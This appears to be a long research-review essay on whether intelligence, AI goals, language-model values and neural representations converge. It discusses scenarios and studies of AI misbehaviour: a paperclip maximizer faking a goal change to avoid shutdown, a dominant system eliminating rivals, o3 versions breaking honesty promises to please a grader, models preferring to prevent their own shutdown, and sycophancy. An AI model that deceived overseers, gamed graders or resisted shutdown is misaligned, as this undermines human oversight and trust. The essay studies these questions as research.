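Flight and echolocation have each evolved several times, but only one lineage has developed advanced technology. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learn from each other to some extent, but they don't build up knowledge over generations in anything like the way humans do. In a model by Muthukrishna and colleagues, this runaway build-up requires several conditions at once, which could explain why other species lack it. They warn that the share of simulated species in each category depends on the settings they chose to try, so we can't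 use the simulation to estimate how rare cumulative culture is in nature.

We also can't learn much about how likely a technological civilization was from the fact that one arose once. The first species to build one may prevent others from doing so, even if the step is easy. And anyone who asks how likely the step was must belong to a species that took it, so they would see at least one example however unlikely it was.

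In *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, Arold (2021) doubts that the step to human intelligence is difficult enough to explain why it happened only once. Tool use, teaching, complex societies and elaborate communication all occur in other animals, and the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain. He suggests that higher intelligence tends to undermine itself. Capuchins, for example, are clever and quarrelsome, and their leading cause of death is fighting with other capuchins. Complex brains may also be more prone to mental illness, and clever animals may use up their resources. Long-tailed macaques on some islands in Thailand open shellfish with stone tools so efficiently that they are depleting the supply, which may eventually make the tools useless.

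These proposed brakes are speculative, and Arold calls the capuchin example anecdotal. He also admits nobody can yet calculate how unlikely it is for one species to have all the necessary traits. If five traits each occurred independently in one species in ten, only one species in 100,000 would have all five. Real traits aren't independent, because some help others to evolve, but a combination of common traits can still be rare.

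The solitary octopus is not a useful guide to cumulative culture. The young have to get close enough to knowledgeable adults to copy them, which is dangerous if adults eat the young. So any species that evolves a technological civilization probably needs some tolerance of others. This constrains its motives, but only loosely. Masters can teach apprentices for pay, for prestige or under threat, and a society could be tolerant toward its own members and ruthless toward everyone else.

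### Does intelligence help a species last?

Even if intelligence evolves repeatedly, it may not be good for the species that have it. Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence has no proven long-term survival value. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The survivors of the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs tended to be small animals that weren't picky about food and could shelter underground or in water. Studies of why some groups survived don't list intelligence among the reasons. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterward, as mammals moved into the niches the dinosaurs had left.

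Intelligence can also help individuals while endangering their species. Klotz cites evidence that birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates, but that large-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction. Klotz attributes this risk to their longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Humans have also created new dangers, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Klotz thinks general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species using it, and extends the worry to artificial general intelligence, even if it is well aligned.

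The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair in one respect, because it sets a group of related species against a single species. The line of ancestors leading to humans is just as old as the one leading to horseshoe crabs, and most species without general intelligence have died out too. Klotz acknowledges that looking only at survivors biases the comparison. He also takes seriously the objection that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid, but replies that humans have so far created new dangers faster than they have learned to control them. His conclusion that the question is open seems right, given only one example and 300,000 years of evidence.

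Intelligence could evolve again even if intelligent species tended not to survive for long. Natural selection mostly favors traits that help individuals leave more offspring than their neighbors, including ones that make the species more likely to die out millions of years later.

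## Competing AI systems: does selection push goals together?

Natural selection gave nearly all animals some of the same goals, such as finding food and avoiding injury. AI systems compete too, for customers, computing power and the attention of developers. If the winners tend to have the same goals, competition could make AI systems converge on them even if they started with very different ones.

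### What selection needs

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires DNA. Individuals have to vary, they have to pass on their features, and some features have to make their owners better at surviving or multiplying.

AI systems meet all three conditions to some degree. Companies build them from different data, designs and instructions, so they vary. A new model often reuses the code, data or network of an older one, or learns by imitating another model's answers, so features pass from one model to the next. Customers and developers abandon some models and use others more widely, so some succeed more than others.

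Small advantages compound quickly. Suppose one type of system grows 2 percent faster per round than its rival. After 350 rounds, the ratio of its numbers to its rival's has grown by a factor of 1.02³⁵⁰, or about 1,000. If it started as one system in a thousand, it now makes up about half of the total, and after another 350 rounds it makes up 99.9 percent.

How long this takes depends on the length of a round. *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (张), a Chinese news report on a podcast conversation, says three AI researchers expect the time between new models to shrink from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour. At three months each, 350 rounds would take about 87 years. They would take about 7 years at a week each, 1 year at a day each and 15 days at an hour each.

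The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts and that it comes from the system's goals. But selection can act on a goal only through the behavior that goal causes. For example, a paperclip maximizer might sell accounting services to pay for factories it plans to build. In the meantime, it could be just as good an accountant as a system whose final goal is good accounting, so customers would have no reason to prefer either. Competition can therefore make behavior converge while final goals stay different.

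Copying can also make AI systems similar. In the same podcast conversation, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, worried that open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) all write like Anthropic's model Claude because many of them learned by imitating it. They inherited this similarity from a common source, so it isn't convergence. Boudry and Friederich add in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection has less effect when developers freely copy improvements from one another, because there are no longer separate lineages to select between.

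### Selfish or domesticated?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will favor selfish AI systems, which spread at the expense of people and other systems. In nature, altruism evolves mainly when it helps relatives or when others return the favor. Hendrycks doubted that either condition would hold between humans and far more capable machines.

Selfish behavior in this sense doesn't require a selfish motive. Two bookkeeping programs might work equally well, but one lets customers move their records to a competitor, while the other stores them in a format that no other program can read. The second program keeps more of its customers, so it spreads, even if nobody set out to make it hard to replace.

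Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is more like breeding animals than like evolution in the wild. Breeders look ahead and choose the traits they want, which can include obedience and gentleness. Sheepdog breeders may compete hard with each other, but this doesn't make their dogs aggressive. AI engineers also make large, planned changes, whereas natural selection mostly works on small, unplanned variations.

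Heylighen goes further and argues that selection makes AI the opposite of selfish. People keep the technologies that are useful to them, so AI systems tend to become submissive and even sycophantic. He sees the danger in this sycophancy, since chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions and suicidal thoughts.

The comparison with breeding is a good answer to the idea that competition must produce selfishness, but breeders can select only for what they notice. A program that only seems useful will spread as well as a useful one until somebody can tell them apart. The bookkeeping customers may not discover the problem until they try to leave.

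Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that if superintelligent systems "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, selection could favor those best at surviving and eliminating competitors. So the argument that AI will become selfish depends on who decides which systems multiply, and it becomes stronger if people hand that decision over to machines.

### Changing goals to win trust

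Bostrom's claim that agents will want to keep their final goals has an exception, because an agent may change a goal to win trust. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that this exception could become very important among competing AI systems. It applies when an agent cares how others treat it and those others can at least partly observe its utility function.

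Suppose a paperclip maximizer could make a million paperclips but has only a 10 percent chance of surviving to do so, because its worried makers will probably switch it off first. On average, it would make 100,000. It could instead visibly rewrite its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and its makers' wishes. If that gave it a 90 percent chance of surviving to make half a million paperclips, the average would be 450,000, so even by its original standard it should change its goal. But if it had more than a 45 percent chance of successfully faking the change and making the full million, it would do better to fake it.

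Miller and colleagues then imagine a much harsher environment, in which many AI systems with the same technology compete for limited resources. Any system slightly less competitive than its neighbors dies, and the systems can't agree to compete less. Each day, every system plays a game with a randomly chosen partner. The two can reliably cooperate only if their utility functions show that both intend to.

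A system that gives 51 percent of its utility function to treating allies well is a more attractive partner than one that gives 50 percent, so rivals have to go to 52 percent, then higher. Eventually, the survivors devote almost everything to influencing other agents and almost nothing to their original goals. If one utility function is best for influencing others, the survivors all end up with nearly the same one.

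This would be convergence on final goals, because the goals themselves would have changed. But Miller and colleagues stress that it is "merely a possibility". If shared goals made it easier to cooperate, the systems could agree to limit the competition, which would remove the pressure that made them alike. If each system's main goal were its own survival, the systems would still be rivals.

A system might also protect its original goal by refusing any change that would make things worse by the original standard. Miller and colleagues show why this protection might be useful. In their example, a paperclip maximizer allies with a thumbtack maximizer, and each agrees to value both products equally. A powerful third system then threatens war unless they adopt its goal of making thumbtacks and ridding the universe of paperclips. The allies calculate that peace would yield enough extra thumbtacks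 to make up for losing every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now aims to eliminate paperclips, although each change was good by the standards it had at the time.

### When the best goal depends on everyone else's

There may be no single best utility function for the systems to converge on. Miller and colleagues give the example of a population of aggressive and passive systems. An aggressive system gets its way against a passive one, but two aggressive systems waste resources fighting. The table adds numbers to the example, showing what a system gets on average from one dispute.

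| Type of system | Against an aggressive system | Against a passive system |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | −2 | 4 |
| Passive | 0 | 2 |

In a population of passive systems, each gets a payoff of 2, but an aggressive newcomer would get 4, so aggression spreads. Once aggressive systems are common, they mostly meet each other and do worse than passive ones. The two types do equally well when each makes up half of the population, with an average payoff of 1. Selection therefore keeps both types in the population and leaves them worse off than if all were passive.

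Different surroundings can have a similar effect, as when competing animals settle into separate niches. If one type of AI system grows 2 percent faster in medical work and another 2 percent faster in customer service, each will take over its own market. Miller and colleagues suggest that one utility function might be best near a black hole and another in the empty space between galaxies. They add that a single master function could specify the best goal for every location, though storing it would take memory.

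### The cost of a narrow goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that the effort of maintaining narrow goals is another reason to expect them to disappear. A paperclip maximizer has to keep translating "paperclip" into new concepts as it learns more physics, and keep treating paperclips as its final goal after it learns that the goal was an accident of training. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, while competing with systems that value intelligence and general capability for their own sake.

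The essay's author expects these rivals to win, because intelligence helps in every niche, while a claw or a shell helps in only a few. On this view, if advanced systems converge on any goal, it would be intelligence itself, not human morality or paperclips. The author doesn't expect such systems to be kind to humans.

The author accepts that a paperclip maximizer could pursue intelligence as a means to its goal, but argues that selection also tests whether a system's motives hold up as it reflects, changes its concepts and meets surprises.

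How much this matters depends on how much a narrow goal slows growth, which nobody has measured. If it slows growth by 2 percent per round, rivals gain a factor of 1,000 in about 350 rounds, compared with about 69,000 rounds if it slows growth by 0.01 percent. A system that values intelligence for its own sake is slowed too, since it has to decide what counts as intelligence, and its answer may also change as it learns.

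The essay's evidence from humans is mixed. Evolution gave people drives for food, status and exploration, and people have since built rockets and particle colliders, founded monasteries, and ruined their lives over chess. This is good evidence that goals can broaden as intelligence grows. But monks and chess players don't seem to be converging on the pursuit of intelligence, so the same examples could equally be evidence of divergence.

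A commenter on the essay objects that ants are very successful because they fit their surroundings well. If small AI agents can copy themselves with almost no resources and steal useful tricks from competitors, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few very intelligent ones. The author replies that ants aren't competing with humans to control the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That seems right about a contest for control, but simple systems with narrow goals could still thrive wherever nobody has a reason to remove them.

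### If one system wins

All these arguments assume continuing competition, and competition may end. One system could improve so quickly that it gains a decisive lead and prevents rivals from appearing. It could then keep even a goal that slows its growth, because no rival would be left to outgrow it. Miller and colleagues agree that an AI system that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its utility function, since it wouldn't need anyone's trust.

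A paperclip maximizer that grows 2 percent more slowly per round than its rivals will eventually fall behind them. But if it starts with a hundred times their resources, it will stay ahead for more than 230 rounds, and its slower growth won't matter if it can shut them down in that time.

The April essay calls this scenario the real crux and gives two answers. One is that a dominant system has to keep thinking in order to watch for new threats, repair itself, manage its resources and police its own descendants. The other is that a system reflective enough to defeat everyone would probably notice that its goal was an accident of training.

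The first answer shows that a dominant system would need to stay intelligent, but not that it would have to value intelligence for its own sake, since it could stay intelligent just to protect its paperclips. The point about descendants is more important. If the system makes many copies of itself and some of them change, selection can start again among the copies. Whether the original goal lasts then depends on how accurately the system copies itself and how well it controls the copies.

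The second answer is weaker, because noticing where a goal came from doesn't necessarily change it. People who learn that evolution gave them their love for their children usually still love them. The essay also lists findings that would count against it, such as capable models that keep their exact training goals even when their concepts change in major ways, or narrow-minded agents that regularly beat intelligence-seeking ones in complex environments.

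### Many values instead of one

Heylighen also expects systems with a single narrow goal to do badly, but he thinks the winners will have many values. He bases this on how evolution built values into animals. Animals can't learn from mistakes that kill them, so evolution gave them internal signals that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous.

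Evolution added many such signals, including pain, hunger, fear, curiosity and attachment. Each responds to particular circumstances, and nothing adds them up into a single score. They often conflict, which Heylighen considers an advantage. A hungry person eats without restraint, then thinks about losing weight after the meal. An animal approaching food may run away when a twig cracks. Because different signals take over in different situations, none pushes behavior to an extreme for long.

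If this is what selection produces, two evolved systems could share many values and still act differently, because they would weigh those values differently or face different circumstances. To establish convergence, we would have to compare their behavior across many situations, not just look for a single top-level goal.

Heylighen uses the same idea against instrumental convergence. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, earthquakes, software bugs and so on, every way of dealing with each, and how those plans might interfere with one another. No computer could finish the calculation. This is a good argument against perfect planning, but not against rough planning. A company can pursue money and influence without listing everything that might go wrong, and an AI system could too.

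He also says that neither the selection pressures on AI nor its training methods would give it a desire for power. That is partly a claim about training, and researchers have begun to measure which motives training strengthens.

### Selection inside training

Developers train many language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (often another program) scores the attempt, and training strengthens the patterns in the network that led to high scores. Heylighen describes this as a faster version of the trial and error in evolution. The attempts vary, successful patterns persist, and unsuccessful ones fade. This selection happens before the model has any customers.

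Selection may favor a motive that nobody intended: wanting a high score from the grader. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the score behaves exactly like one that cares about the developers' wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

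The researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

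| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar average trend across 14 coding tests, where the documents described preferences about details such as quotation mark style. When the documents put two other parties, such as users and developers, in conflict, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the later versions had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just to invented documents in general.

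The evidence is limited because these versions of o3 had no safety training and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. They also came from a single training run, so their similarities can't show that unrelated models converge. Højmark and colleagues do cite signs of the same motive in another company's model. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to fit.

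### Why varied training might favor the same goal

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favors reward-seeking. It suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

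The growth example shows why this could happen. Suppose a strategy becomes 2 percent stronger in each round of training where it helps, and a model starts with a habit that helps with only one kind of task but is 100 times as strong as its tendency to seek reward. If all 350 rounds use that kind of task, both grow by a factor of about 1,000, and the habit stays 100 times as strong. Now suppose the rounds are divided equally among ten kinds of task, each with its own habit of the same initial strength. Each habit helps in only 35 rounds and doubles, while reward-seeking helps in all 350 and grows by a factor of about 1,000. Reward-seeking ends up about five times as strong as each habit.

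If models with different starting points, trained on different tasks, all came to want high scores, their goals would have converged. But they might share that goal only in the limited sense that two chess players both want to win. One model's grader might reward caution and another's might reward speed, so the two models could behave in opposite ways.

Training may not single out reward-seeking, either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of a family of motives that do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. For example, a model that wants high scores and a model that wants to keep its network unchanged could both try to please the grader. Some training techniques may also help the motives developers intend to perform nearly as well. A model's starting point matters too. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on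 rl dynamics* examines "rich-get-richer" effects, in which patterns that are already common have more chances to earn reward, so models that begin with different habits might stay different.

Højmark and colleagues' test also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. The second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing graders who could no longer affect anything it cared about. Two models of this kind could behave alike throughout training and then pursue completely different goals.

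## Language models: do more capable models share values?

Training can make language models behave alike without giving them the same goals, so researchers have also tried to measure what the models prefer. If models from different companies prefer increasingly similar things as they become more capable, their goals may be converging. But the similarity may just come from their training text, which is much the same for most of these models.

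### How to measure a model's preferences

Researchers usually measure a model's values by asking it to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 and receiving a ceramic mug, and to answer only "A" or "B". They ask many times and swap the order of the options, because some models tend to pick whichever comes first. This gives the percentage of times the model picks each outcome in a pair. A program then searches for the utilities that best fit all the percentages.

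A common way to do this is the Thurstone model, which allows for some inconsistency. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and assumes that the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.5, and both have a variance of 1. The fraction is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, so the model chooses x about 64 percent of the time. If both variances were 0.1, it would choose x about 87 percent of the time.

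Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of utilities. For example, a model might prefer a mug to a pen, a pen to a book, and a book to a mug. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle like this in about a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. A low rate of cycles is therefore one sign of coherent preferences, but it doesn't show whether the model values anything for its own sake.

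### The claim from 2025

The best-known claim that models' values converge comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, and measured capability by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Models with higher scores had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest models, less than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle. A single set of utilities also fit the more capable models' choices better.

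Mazeika and colleagues compared pairs of models by listing each model's utilities as numbers and calculating the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. More capable models had more similar utilities. Differences among models with similar exam scores also shrank as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.976 between score and difference. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because each data point combines a model with the four models closest to it in score, so adjacent points mostly cover the same models.

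Noise could also explain part of the trend. Suppose two models have identical preferences, but erratic answers cause half of the variation in each one's measured utilities. The correlation between the two sets of utilities will be only 0.5. If erratic answers cause a tenth of the variation, the correlation will be 0.9. So if weaker models answer more erratically, measured similarity will rise with capability even if all the models have the same underlying preferences.

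Some of the outcomes also concern the model itself, such as stopping an attempt to shut it down, so two models could each rank preventing its own shutdown highly and still be rivals.

Mazeika and colleagues also reported some disturbing preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. GPT-4o was among the most capable models they tested but is far weaker than today's best, so their results should be tested on current AI rather than assumed to describe it.

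### Do the preferences hold up?

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences depend on what it is doing. They gave five models the same choices in five contexts: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. Each model chose between all 1,225 pairs of 50 outcomes 20 times in each context, giving 122,500 votes per model.

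The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means exactly the same order. But on average 60.8 percent of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts.

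This weakens the idea that a model has fixed exchange rates between, for example, lives in different countries. It leaves the broader claim mostly intact, since a model that prefers curing Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war does so in any context. But models can easily agree on such broad preferences, because nearly every text that mentions nuclear war treats it as a disaster. Two models could agree about nuclear war and still disagree on most questions that divide people.

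In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) further challenge the claim about coherence. They wrote weaker and stronger versions of outcomes from the earlier study, making a seven-step ladder for each. A ladder about religious freedom might run from permission to pray at home to full protection for public worship. If a model prefers one step to an unrelated outcome, it should also prefer every higher step to that outcome.

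The test compared each step of 100 ladders with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improved. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5 percent. The models did recognize the order of the steps, since they picked the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97 percent of the time. The table gives the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering.

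| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved coherence at every size, but the largest version was less coherent than the middle one. This counts against the claim that coherence simply rises with scale, at least within one family of recent models.

The test is strict, however, because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up had an independent 92 percent chance of going the right way, a model would pass only about 61 percent of the time. But a model that ignores the improvements altogether passes, because it never dips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1 percent with reasoning, but its choices changed unusually little from step to step.

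Even a coherent ranking may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models, then had them write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese in tasks framed as competitions. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other AI models then judged pairs of texts without being told which outcome was at stake for each.

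Leaving out ties, the judges preferred the text written for the favored outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A direct instruction to try hard produced the better text 76.8 percent of the time, so the models weren't already doing their best. The promised outcomes did have some effect, because the models' work got worse when the sponsor was going to fund something plainly harmful.

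Mazeika and colleagues argued that capable models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions. Zhou and Ackerman's result doesn't refute this, since a model can choose an outcome without working harder for it, and it may not believe in the sponsor. But the result shows that a strong preference in a survey doesn't necessarily motivate a model elsewhere. Even if two models gave identical answers about which outcomes they prefer, we couldn't conclude that they would pursue the same ones.

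### When models have to do what they choose

A newer paper, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, avoids some of these problems by requiring models to start whichever of two tasks they choose. The study covered 20 models from ten companies, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

More capable models again had fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer. This seems to conflict with the ladder results, but Wang and colleagues looked for circular choices in models that differed enormously in ability, while the GPT-5.4 comparison tested closely related models for a stricter kind of consistency. For choices between occupational tasks, the trend toward coherence largely disappeared once Wang and colleagues removed models that strongly favored the first or second option.

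The models had similar preferences about which questions to answer, with a median rank correlation between two models of about 0.79 across ten types of question. Nearly all of them preferred abstract, reflective questions most, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting, and they avoided ethical judgments and product recommendations. Their preferences among occupational tasks were less similar, with typical correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 across nine sectors and some pairs near zero. Models of similar capability tended to have similar preferences. This may be because some preferences appear only with greater capability, or because companies have changed how they train their models.

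Wang and colleagues also gave the models free time. When the models could write about anything, 84 percent of their essays were contemplative, most often about memory and attention. When they had a web browser and could run programs, their choices differed more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. So models that write similar essays may still act differently when they have more options. Wang and colleagues cite a similar result from Huang, Qin and colleagues. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that models agreed almost perfectly in the values they stated but often didn't act on them.

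### Alike in what they write and notice

Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and looked closely at 25 of them. They measured similarity with a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers with similar meanings. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

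Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers are hard to interpret without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, so much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. But the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

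Newer models still usually compare time to a river, which appeared in 80.5 percent of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 recent models. The rest included many less common ideas, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

Neither study compared the models with people. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) did so in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, using passages that readers had highlighted on the web for their own purposes. They asked 18 models to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance. For a typical document of 70 sentences, they compared sets of 14. Two readers had about 4.1 sentences in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had about 8.7.

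Some overlap is expected because important sentences tend to appear in certain places. After correcting for position and length, two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 2.8 more, and the median pair of models shared about 1.3 more. Two models from 2024 shared about 0.8 more sentences than expected, and two from 2026 shared about 2.5 more. Larger models also agreed more, and Nakayashiki and Watanabe couldn't separate the effects of size and recency.

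This is some of the best evidence that newer models are becoming more alike, but it concerns judgments of importance, not goals. The comparison with readers is also uneven because the models all had the same instruction and the readers had none. A student revising for an exam and a journalist looking for a quote would mark different sentences even if they agreed on which were important.

The advice a model gives is some evidence of its values. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. All three models tended to favor exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection with others. The models come from three companies in two countries, so this tendency isn't specific to one developer, but all three could have picked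 it up from similar text.

### Inherited or discovered?

Mazeika and colleagues suspected that overlapping training data caused the likeness they found. If so, the likeness would reflect shared ancestry rather than convergence. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then train it to be a useful assistant, for example by having it imitate good answers (fine-tuning) or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Models could inherit values at either stage.

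In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining has a lasting effect on the values of reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. Developers usually make a reward model by training a pretrained language model further on people's choices between answers. The researchers studied ten reward models, some built from Meta's Llama and the others from Google's Gemma.

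Christian and colleagues asked questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave to every possible one-word answer. The Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The language models from which the reward models were built already had the same leanings.

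The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 preferences to mostly remove it, and even then reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. So giving models the same further training makes them more alike, but doesn't necessarily remove their initial differences.

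Post-training can also make models' values more alike. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three pretrained models on answers to survey questions that divide groups such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. On the questions covered in training, all three models leaned further toward the majority than the training data did. This was true even when the researchers measured the probabilities each model gave to all the possible answers, not just its top answer. Two companies whose data lean slightly toward the same group could therefore end up with models that lean strongly toward it.

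Liu and colleagues also used models with such leanings to teach smaller models from other families. The smaller models picked up the leanings even though the teaching material contained no explicit questions about opinions. Values could therefore spread from one company's models to another's without anyone intending it.

*Value Drifts* (2025) found that fine-tuning on example answers largely sets a model's values, while the usual preference data changes them little, because the preferred and rejected answers tend to express similar values. When models share values, similar example answers may therefore explain more of the similarity than similar preference data does.

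A few people have looked for moral agreement that comes from reasoning rather than inherited values. In a 180-trial experiment posted on an internet forum, models had to decide whether a mining company should force an intelligent alien species to work without pay. Some of the more capable models rejected the plan more often than the weakest one. But there were only 20 trials per model in each condition, the experimenter alone classified the answers, and the most capable model refused to take part. The rejections could also have come from inherited values, because the species is invented but the scenario is plainly about slavery, which modern writing overwhelmingly condemns.

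### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive test would start with models that have different values and check whether they grow more alike as they become more capable. Researchers could assemble two large collections of text that cover the same facts and skills but express different values, such as independence in one and close relationships in the other. They could do the same for the example answers used in fine-tuning. They would then train models of several sizes on every combination of text and answers, and measure the models' preferences before and after fine-tuning.

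The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Pair of models | Likeness comes from pretraining text | Likeness comes from later training | Likeness comes from capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, different later training | Alike | Different | More alike as they grow |
| Different text, same later training | Different | Alike | More alike as they grow |
| Different text, different later training | Different | Different | More alike as they grow |

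Only the last row separates capability from both kinds of inheritance. The researchers would also have to check how consistently each model answers when asked again, to rule out noise, and test what the models do as well as what they choose in surveys. Small models may be too erratic to have measurable preferences, and training large ones from scratch many times would be expensive. The experiment also couldn't remove everything the models have in common, because people wrote both collections of text.

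Existing models offer a rough version of the last row. Llama and Gemma models differ in both their pretraining and their later training, and Christian and colleagues compared 21 pairs of them, with sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In every pair, the Llama model leaned more toward "freedom" and the Gemma model more toward "love", and the gap generally widened as the models got larger. If greater capability made values converge, the gap should have narrowed. However, the comparison covers only one pair of values, and the measure gives more weight to words that a model is likely to say, so some of the widening may come from larger models being more confident in their answers.

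## Neural networks: do different models form the same picture of the world?

AI models with different preferences may still encode the world in similar ways. For example, two networks could both encode a photo of a wolf much like a photo of a dog, and very differently from a photo of a truck. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks encode the same things in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if one learned only from images and another only from text.

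The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. Images and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and Huh and colleagues suggest that models are coming to share a statistical picture of that world.

### Two ways to measure likeness

A network encodes each input as a long list of numbers. The tenth number in one network's list doesn't correspond to the tenth in another's, so researchers compare which inputs each network treats as similar. To compare an image model with a language model, they give the image model photos and the language model the matching captions.

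One measure is neighbor overlap, the share of an item's nearest neighbors that two models have in common. An item's nearest neighbors in a model are the items that the model encodes most similarly to it. If a dog's two nearest neighbors are the wolf and the fox in one model and the wolf and the cat in the other, the overlap is 1/2.

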